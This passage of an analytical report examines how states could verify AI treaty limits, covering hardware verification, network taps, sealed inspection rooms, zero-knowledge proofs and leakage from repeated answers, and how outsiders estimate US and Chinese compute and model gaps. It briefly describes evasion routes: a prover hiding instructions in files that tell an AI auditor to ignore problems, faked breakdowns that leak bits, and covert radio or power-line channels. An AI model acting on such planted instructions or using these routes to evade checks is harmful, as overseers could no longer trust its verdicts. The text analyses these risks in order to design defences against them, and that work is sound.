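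Vaynman and Volpe predict that the same two problems will be insurmountable for AI. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and governments will not want to show code that many other systems share. Their evidence is indirect. Their sample excludes technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, so their prediction about AI is an extrapolation. They also held monitoring technology constant, but an instrument that answers one question could let inspectors check a widely used technology without seeing everything around it. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that this can work, at least where the technology is common in industry but has only a narrow military role.

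If a treaty limited all large training runs, whatever their purpose, inspectors would not have to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. But such a treaty would also restrict valuable civilian work, and inspections would still risk exposing secrets because the same data centres serve many users.

Baker is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. He argues that if engineers develop secure and affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what runs on them, the remaining difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear inspectors have overcome. He also recommends starting with a limited system, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. At the Votkinsk gate, for example, American monitors stayed after the INF inspections ended in 2001, watching for long-range missiles under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009.

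## Designs for proving compliance with an AI limit while hiding the rest

An inspector can count covered warheads without learning how they work, but anyone who can read an AI model's files can copy them. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to check a computation without letting the checker see it. They call the party under inspection the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

Most of the designs use a cryptographic commitment, in which software turns a file into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a different file with the same hash. A country can therefore give its rival hashes of its training records without revealing the records. If the rival later asks to check one of them, the country cannot substitute a cleaner version, because the hash would not match.

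### A data centre that both sides have checked

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, proposes that each country install narrow-purpose verification hardware in its data centres. It also proposes that the two sides jointly set up a separate data centre that both have verified.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains that while the prover's chips train or run a model, the added hardware produces commitments that the verifier can rely on. Later the prover brings the original data to the joint data centre, where computers confirm that it matches the commitments. The verifier's tests then run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

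The tests can stay secret too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a prover that knew the questions could train its model to pass the test.

Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread a large training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but forecast that states could do so after five years of serious effort, using hardware that engineers still have to build.

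The nearest existing technology is confidential computing, a feature of some chips that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and can show which program ran. In a demonstration using this kind of technology, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could apply the approach at scale now, but warns that chip makers did not design it to withstand attacks by the United States or China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds Nvidia's version for the H100 better suited to checks on a single chip than to a full frontier training run.

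### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. A verifier has to confirm that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that no large undeclared uses exist. They describe six largely independent approaches, drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts:

| Approach | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Traces of the work each chip does | One side may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
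| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Physical signals such as power use, compared with declared work | Probably needs separate trusted computers to rerun the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie well |
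| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. But a government that controlled both the site and its staff might defeat several at once, so the real figure would probably be lower.

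Governments could start the three approaches that rely on people fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone only weakly constrain hidden computation.

The approaches most ready for use are also the worst at revealing compliance while hiding everything else. Programmers can write a checking program that keeps only its result, but an engineer who reports a secret training run may also know how good the model was.

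### Adding monitors to existing data centres

Replacing the world's AI chips with more trustworthy ones would take years. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes equipment that could go into data centres already in use. MIRI published the paper in June as a working draft and invited specialists to find its faults.

Suppose a user's question to a model reaches a group of a few hundred chips through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable copies the traffic, hashes it in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes, so the traffic itself stays with the prover. The prover receives the same outgoing signal as the verifier and recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

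Later the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its data centre. The room holds at least three sets of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and looks for violations. All the sets must agree before any result leaves the room. If they find nothing wrong, the result can be just a list of the hashes they checked.

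The two governments never have to trust the same computer chip, though they do have to trust some simple optical parts, such as splitters that divide a beam of light between two glass fibres. They can examine these parts under a microscope.

Rerunning a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The prover therefore has to record details such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chips processed together. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its technical papers includes a demonstration that inference (running a finished model) can be reproduced exactly. Cankaya's prototype did this for a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and Cankaya had not yet tried to make it fast.

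*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that the verifier measure how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of a model's output. The better the prediction, the less room the prover has to smuggle out the results of hidden work.

### Costs and error rates

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections, which carry relatively little data, would cost under 0.01 per cent of the data centre's total cost, and taps on its internal connections about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Monitoring a training run requires either internal taps or a secure perimeter that may have to enclose the whole cluster, so training, which most proposals would limit, is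 also more expensive to check. The estimates cover only the taps, not the sealed rooms, guards or shielding.

Random sampling keeps the rest affordable. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of records are false, a verifier that makes 300 checks has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.1 per cent are false, it needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, but the calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false record and that hidden work leaves a record. A prover could try to send results out by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks engineers can keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second but not stop them completely.

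False alarms matter as much as missed violations. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of computations a day. If it screened five million and one in a million failed by accident, it would produce five false alarms a day. No one has measured the real rate of accidental failures. Governments would need an agreed way to investigate alarms, since a prover that cheated could blame a malfunction.

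### Cryptographic proofs of inference and training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the sealed room. The prover rewrites the AI computation as a long list of equations, commits to the model's weights, and proves that it knows values that satisfy every equation. The verifier checks the proof without its equipment touching the prover's data.

The difficulty is cost. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or fragments of words. That is about 108 proofs a day. For a company with 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day, Cankaya calculates what a day without a failed proof would establish:

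| Chips making proofs | Proofs a day | Largest share of forbidden requests that could have gone unnoticed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | 0.0028% |

Even 1,000 chips would be 0.5 per cent of the fleet. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation if the trend measured on smaller models continued. Checks also accumulate, so one chip making proofs for 100 days is about as likely to catch a steady violation as 100 chips making them for one day.

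Proving facts about training is much further from being practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model and takes less computation than training one from scratch. At that ratio, proving one step in every 100,000 would add 1 per cent to the cost of a run, but a run of a million steps would yield only ten checks. Ten checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a fraud only if at least 26 per cent of the steps were false. Splitting the steps into smaller pieces would give the verifier more samples at the same cost.

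Companies have their own reasons to develop proofs of inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes Anthropic's public commitment to prototype "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could tie them to a particular set of weights. The signatures could help a company detect tampering with its model. Under a treaty, they could show that an approved model produced an answer, but not how much compute went into training it.

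### Rules that depend on someone's judgement

A count of operations is arithmetic, so a proof can cover it. A limit on what a model may do could instead depend on an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that there is no general way for a prover to show that such an outside source would approve its data while keeping the data secret, even if both sides may compute for much longer than the original task took.

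In a simplified version of the argument, a company claims to have a drug molecule that passes all of a laboratory's tests. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend that the laboratory had approved it, and send exactly the messages that an honest company would send. The verifier can tell the cheat from the honest company only by asking the laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

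The problem disappears if the laboratory digitally signs its results, because the company can then prove that it holds genuine signed results for a molecule without naming the molecule. In an AI agreement, an evaluation team could test a model and sign the scores, but the team would see what it was testing, and both governments would have to trust the team. Some capability tests, such as a multiple-choice exam with a fixed answer key, avoid the problem anyway because they are ordinary computation.

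Another approach is to use an AI system as the judge. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, put an AI auditor in protected hardware, where it could read private files but answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor checked whether the code published with 21 computer science papers matched the papers, and it distinguished the right code from code that belonged to something else.

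A prover could hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to ignore problems. Rowstron does not prevent this but keeps a signed record of what the auditor read, so a later investigation could find them. In one mode, the auditor also relies on a more capable model run by an outside AI company, which sees some of the private data.

### What ten answers can reveal

These designs mainly protect weights, code and data, which are large. But one number may be enough to show where a party stands relative to others, and a few short answers can disclose most of that information.

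Suppose a verifier knows only that a rival's largest training run used less than 1.024 × 10²⁷ operations. It may ask whether the run exceeded any figure it chooses, and each time it chooses the middle of the remaining range. The run in the earlier example used about 3.456 × 10²⁶ operations. In units of 10²⁴ operations, the questions go like this:

| Question | Was the run above… | Answer | Range left |
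|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | No | 0 to 512 |
| 2 | 256 | Yes | 256 to 512 |
| 3 | 384 | No | 256 to 384 |
| 4 | 320 | Yes | 320 to 384 |
| 5 | 352 | No | 320 to 352 |
| 10 | 345 | Yes | 345 to 346 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original size. Zero-knowledge proofs would not prevent this, because each proof would hide everything except the answer, and the answers alone narrow the range. A rival does not need that much precision. If it knows that a lead is between zero and two years, three answers narrow it to a three-month range.

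Setting the thresholds in the treaty removes most of the danger. Ten thresholds chosen in advance would place the run in one of 11 bands instead of one of 1,024. A single limit that nobody may exceed reveals even less, since every compliant party gives the same answer.

A single threshold reveals more if the parties are allowed to cross it. Under Daley's agreement, a country can exceed the threshold as long as it declares the run. If one country first declares such a run in March and the other in December, both learn that the second reached that scale about nine months after the first.

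Thresholds would also have to fall as algorithms improved, and checking compliance with each new one could reveal more about each side. Governments could agree on a schedule of reductions at the start, so that neither could use the result of one check to choose the next threshold. But if algorithms improved faster than expected, the governments would have to negotiate again.

### Limiting, delaying and pooling the answers

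Limiting the number of questions reduces what a verifier can learn. Rowstron's system allows about 40 questions in a session. Each has four possible answers, so an answer carries at most two bits and a session can leak at most about 80. That is far too little to copy a model's weights, which take up many billions of bits, but it is eight times what the search above needs. To hide who is ahead, the parties would have to allow only a few answers over the life of the agreement.

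Breakdowns must also count as answers, because the verifier's computer in Cankaya's sealed room could be programmed to fake a malfunction whenever a secret figure was above a certain value. Each false breakdown would leak one bit, and ten could reveal as much as the ten questions did. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly concludes that, in AI oversight generally, accurate exchanges can gradually disclose a secret, including through aborted checks. It suggests shorter exchanges, restricted access to transcripts and less precise reports.

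Delay makes a report less useful to a competitor. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-month-old figure understates the present one by a factor of about 2.2, although a rival who knows the growth rate can correct for this. But violations must be reported immediately, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, delay makes breaking away more tempting. The parties could delay routine figures and send alarms at once. Everyone would then learn little from the absence of an alarm except that no one had been caught above the limit.

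A pooled report gives one result for several facilities or companies. It could keep other American companies from learning which one was ahead. Two countries could not hide their figures from each other by publishing a combined total, since each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

A treaty that fixed ratios would need each side's real starting figures. A third party could hold these and announce only whether each side was keeping to its share. Both sides would have to trust the third party not to leak the figures, which is the same weakness Coe and Vaynman found in neutral inspectors. They could reduce the risk by encrypting the figures and dividing the key among several institutions, so that no single institution could read them. Evaluators who see a company's confidential data, as METR did at Anthropic, already play a similar role.

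None of these remedies hides what the verifier learns from the equipment. If each tap covers 200 chips, a country that agrees to 500 taps reveals that it has about 100,000 chips at monitored sites. The number of hashes arriving each day could indicate how much traffic the chips handle, unless the prover pads the traffic with meaningless data. Standard proofs of inference hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, including its number of layers. Cankaya notes that a newer method hides the architecture but still reveals the model's approximate size.

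### Daley's test

To catch leaks like these, Daley requires filterability, meaning that the inspected party can check what monitors collect and pass on. A technical body would first state which adversary it had in mind and what each instrument could reveal beyond compliance. It would then test what leaked when someone asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other information, such as satellite images, hiring and publications. Monitors could keep data only for a limited time.

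Cankaya's system meets part of this test well, since the prover sees every signal that leaves the taps and the sealed room. It does less well on data retention, because the prover has to preserve sensitive records for as long as the verifier may ask about old hashes. The verifier can ask at any time, which helps it catch cheating by re-examining past work with better software. No design can control what a rival learns by combining the number of taps with a satellite photograph.

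Daley cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show leakage could be filtered out across a whole agreement facing a hostile state.

### Untrusted chips and missing chips

Sceptics doubt that rival states could ever trust the hardware. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding or moving any parts, and that such a change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

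Cankaya proposes letting each side bring its own computers and comparing the results. This avoids relying on a trusted chip, but it puts the verifier's programmable machines in a room with the prover's weights and customer data, where Cankaya concedes that even a leak of a few bits could matter. Building such a room in every data centre creates many places to guard, while sharing one among several requires moving the secrets to it. Some of the equipment does not exist yet, including a tamper-resistant version of the filter that would strip hidden signals from network traffic.

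More basically, a verifier can install taps only where it knows there are chips. Baker and colleagues list hidden data centres as a separate problem, and intelligence and whistleblowers are the most likely ways to find them. A country that hid 50,000 chips could train a large model on them while every check at its declared sites found no violation.

To rule this out, a verifier would want a full register of chips, which is also one of the best guides to a country's strength. A country could add random characters to each site's entry, so that its rival could not find the numbers by guessing, then hash each entry and hand over only the hashes. It would reveal an entry only when inspectors visited that site. Inspectors who found a data centre could then check that the country had listed it. But they could not add up the entries and compare the total with chip makers' sales, a comparison that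 might reveal that 50,000 chips were missing.

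## What outsiders can already tell about national AI strength

Even if a country uses hashes to conceal its chip register, it cannot easily hide a data center that uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites photograph the building, its suppliers publish accounts, and customs officers record the chips that arrive. One could therefore argue that verification would reveal little about national AI strength that outsiders don't already know.

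Public evidence shows that the United States is far ahead of China in compute and some months ahead in released models. The evidence is much weaker on the size of the lead, and weaker still on unreleased work in either country.

### From a photograph to megawatts

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its staff find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and recognised them as Amazon's because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

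A modern AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful for estimating its power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. They then divide by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting. The result is an estimate of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment.

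At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow given in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

The method is not always so accurate. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Epoch AI's results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other evidence, but it had already adjusted the model to fit those values. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Its analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

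Other documents can narrow the range. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and size. Companies and grid operators sometimes publish power figures too. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources that gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts for the total power of each building, and it settled on 147.

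### One Chinese site, from image to training run

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was finished, and a satellite image showed coloured smears at its cooling fans. Satellite cameras record different colours a moment apart, so a fan leaves a smear only if it is turning. In May 2026 a second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August.

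The three buildings had an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power. Analysts cannot see the chips, so they infer the type from what the owner was making or buying at the time, in this case Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. They also assume about 76 per cent of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same maximum speed. The site comes to about 81,000 H100 equivalents.

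Each H100 equivalent performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the site's maximum speed is 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The speed per chip is twice that in the earlier nine-month example because Epoch AI counts operations on less precise 8-bit numbers, which it believes most leading developers now use for training. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 15 to 35 per cent of its maximum speed, the run would use 2.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

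| Step | Estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings in use | 3 | A building may start work before or after the image suggests |
| IT power | 170 megawatts | A factor of 1.4 either way gives 121 to 238 megawatts |
| Chips | 81,000 H100 equivalents | Chip type and the share of racks in use |
| Maximum speed | 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second | Real work runs well below the maximum |
| A 100-day training run | 2.1–4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Utilisation, and whether the site trains models at all |

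Estimates of compute based on a site's power depend heavily on which chips it uses. Horinger has about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI works out to nearly 900. An analyst who wrongly assumed that Horinger used OpenAI's mix of chips would report almost twice its true compute. If all the racks at Horinger were full, it would hold about 107,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000.

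Even if an outsider identifies the chips and occupancy correctly, the combined errors in power and utilisation widen the estimate for the training run to between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is about 4.6 times the bottom. Leading training runs grow fivefold a year, so the gap equals 11 months of growth. A photograph can therefore show that Huawei has a large site, but not whether a model trained there would be at the frontier or most of a year behind.

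Outsiders can also use public evidence to predict when new computing capacity will come online. In September 2026 a local government announced that a fourth building had passed a completion filing, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating in late December. A fifth should follow in early 2028 and bring the campus to about 141,000 H100 equivalents. The 2028 date is less certain because it is estimated from how long earlier buildings took.

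### Counting chips as companies sell them

Epoch AI has not found most of the world's AI data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that an earlier dataset covered 10 to 20 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that it covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of global AI compute. By 3 December the share was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide because analysts do not know exactly how much compute exists.

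Outsiders can estimate a country's total AI chips from sales, without finding every building that houses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies mainly on companies' comments on their earnings, chip prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Customs records help show where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

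Horinger has 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than a million H100 equivalents, over half of what all of China probably had at the end of 2025.

China's total is harder to estimate because its companies get compute through legal imports, domestic production, smuggling and rental abroad. Analysts know most about the first two. Epoch AI estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or just over 5 per cent of the total computing power of the world's leading AI chips.

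### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the upper figure is right, smugglers had supplied most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI started its estimate by adding up alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, involving servers from the American company Supermicro and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of this total. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted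 compute, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true share could plausibly be from 10 to 80 per cent.

Epoch AI also multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the amount each one sold. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly similar. Their agreement adds less confidence than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed the Center's method for counting dealers.

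Trade records suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Tracing individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million, which is less than half a per cent of the gap between the two countries' figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

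China bought legally or made 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips brings its total at the end of 2025 to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. That is roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the world's stock, which fits the customs-based figure of about 10 per cent. The American total would be between five and ten times as large. The United States is therefore ahead under any plausible amount of smuggling, but the high Chinese total is almost double the low one. Computing power sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the difference equals about eight months of growth.

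### Domestic and rented chips

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped by Huawei in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. These counts can overstate how close Huawei is to Nvidia. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that even the newer Ascend 950DT has about half the maximum speed of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign supplies of the fast memory that AI chips need, the share could be around 1 per cent in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year.

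Leaks give a similar picture. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told his investors that the company needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. TechNode (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how many chips Huawei can make. These chips are meant to run finished models rather than train new ones, but a rival who saw only the finished building might mistake it for a training site.

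Rented chips are the least certain part of China's estimated computing power. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use chips in foreign data centres, with some restrictions on who rents them and for what. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May 2026, estimated that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. Its author knew of no cloud company that shared the true figure with the public or the American government.

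At the top of the range, Chinese companies would be using several times more compute abroad than they had at home. This is an upper bound, not a likely figure, but a count of chips in China could still badly understate what Chinese labs can train. In a crisis, the United States could order its cloud companies to cut off Chinese customers, so rented chips would be of little use to China in a secret race after an agreement collapsed.

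### Which country is easier to see

American companies must tell investors what they spend, and local governments often put construction permits online. China's local governments announce new projects and its state-owned companies publish tenders for servers, but permits are harder to find there. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the available figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound. They left China out of a chart of planned construction because they had too little information.

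The Chinese government also discourages some kinds of research. According to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, the government blacklisted TechInsights in 2025 after the firm, which takes chips apart to see who made them, exposed Huawei's reliance on foreign hardware. This sort of evidence may get scarcer, which would leave rivals more dependent on Huawei's own statements about production.

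Much about American compute is hidden as well. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet it has no obvious cooling fans. AI companies rent most of their chips from larger firms such as Microsoft and Oracle, often under secret contracts, so Epoch AI can estimate who owns the chips better than who uses them. Some of the best data are sold rather than published. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centres to private companies.

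Outsiders can learn more about China's AI models than about America's, but the reverse is true of chips. Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and examine them. The leading American models are closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot study how they are built. A chip register would therefore reveal more about China, while an agreement to test models would probably reveal more about the United States.

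### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure how far one AI model trails another by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score on a test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

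The size of the gap depends on the date on which it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model had already been available through Moonshot's own service since about 24 October, and measuring on that date gives 53 days. The 93-day figure includes the month after the release and will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. None of these numbers measures how long Moonshot will need to match Claude Fable 5.2.

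Other tests give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill. The British government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an overall average gap of four months for the first part of 2026, and about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs.

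| What the test measures | Open-weight models tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | The most capable at each time | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, British government tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Several | About 7 months |

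Developers put more effort into some skills than others, so a model can be three months behind at general tasks and seven months behind at a particular one. They can also train their models, deliberately or not, on questions from published tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Public benchmarks may therefore make a follower look much closer than it is.

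Some developers also reduce their models' abilities on purpose. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks on software and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. A rival's cybersecurity test of the public version would therefore reflect Moonshot's release policy as well as its skill, and the company may still have the stronger version.

These comparisons measure the gap between open and closed models, which only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, further behind than the Chinese model Kimi, although Amazon is an American company. A Chinese lab could also keep a better model closed.

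### Why compute and capability disagree

A country with one-seventh of America's compute would need about 26 months to reach America's current level if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year. Yet released Chinese models are only about three to seven months behind American ones.

This is partly because a national total includes chips that are not used to train the best models. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs. China could therefore have far fewer chips overall and still give one lab enough for a competitive model. Followers also save compute by copying methods that others have shown to work. In addition, the Chinese total does not include rented chips.

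Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes. Anyone can see that Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the weights do not show how much computation was used to train them. Moonshot said only that the new version had received substantially more reinforcement learning compute. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. The chips' location matters because the United States might be able to cut off access to chips in Thailand but not in China.

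The three-month gap is consistent with two quite different forecasts for Moonshot, depending on how much compute it used. If it used very little, its methods must be excellent and more chips would make it a formidable competitor. If it used a great deal, it is closer to its limit.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem for outsiders. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If an American lab finished a model four months before releasing it and a Chinese lab finished its own one month before release, the real gap would be six months when the public gap was three. The American companies disclosed some of what they had not released in late 2026, but they chose when and how to do so.

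### What an agreement would add

People who think secrecy is already lost can point out that the United States and China don't need inspectors to learn who is ahead. The American lead in compute is larger than the errors in the estimates, and a rival can watch a new data centre for a year or more before it opens. Testers measure new models soon after their release. If knowledge of the gap were going to make China race or the United States complacent, it could have done so already.

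This argument is strong for an agreement that only counts chips at large sites, but weaker for one that examines training runs, because the remaining secrets would help a country decide whether to sprint. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a narrow gap and a wide one can lead to opposite behaviour, but outsiders cannot reliably tell a three-month lead from a six-month one using public evidence.

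The likely additions can be estimated from the figures above, though the last column is a judgement about what the agreements would require:

| Subject | What the public can tell | What an agreement might add |
|---|---|---|
| Which country has more compute | The United States, by roughly five to ten times | Almost nothing |
| China's stock of chips | 1.5–2.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | A nearly exact count, but only of declared chips |
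| A training run at a known site | A range equal to about 11 months of growth | The total, if monitors receive the run's records |
| How a country divides its compute | Partial estimates for a few companies | A detailed account, if sites must log their work |
| Released models | A gap of about two to ten months, depending on the test and the date | Little |
| Unreleased models | Occasional claims by their developers | Test results, if the agreement limits capability |

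The American government would gain more from a regular count of chips, such as the register in MIRI's draft treaty, because China's total is less certain. The Chinese government can already estimate how many chips America has, but not what OpenAI or Anthropic does with them, so it would gain more from records of use.

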